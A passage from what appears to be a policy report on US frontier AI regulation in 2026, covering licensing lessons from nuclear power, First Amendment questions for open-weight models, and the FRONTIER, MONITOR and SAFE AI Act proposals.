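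Licensing costs helped to discourage companies from building nuclear reactors. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because much of that cost came from construction and AI developers have no shortage of customers. But an agency that demanded proof of a one-in-a-million failure rate could stop frontier AI in practice, because no developer can provide it. The nuclear precedent is a good reason to set achievable requirements, firm deadlines and a short list of covered risks, but it gives little reason to deny an agency the power to stop a model that tests have shown to be dangerous.

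Models with published weights raise a separate legal problem, because American courts have not settled whether weights count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case they do. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court to prove that a ban was justified. ARI's emergency orders come close to meeting these requirements, while the June order met none of them. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models at all. American licensing also could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that anyone in the world can download.

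### Bills after the November elections

For most of 2026, Congress could not agree on federal AI regulation. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also have barred states for three years from regulating model development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September included a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models, but that it too would have overridden state laws.

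ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, resisted that exchange in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a separate safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

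The proposals have become stronger since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Three were under discussion on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
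| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | A licence before any release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards before internal or public use |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs' office, and later released a full draft. The act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

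Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the standards would apply from September 2028. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have no published criteria for deciding when to do so, which is roughly the situation now.

None of the three bills is likely to pass in its present form. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new one. Only one Republican has put her name to any of them, and Trump opposed federal legislation as recently as September. Democrats can hold hearings and pass a bill by simple majority in the House, but they would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.
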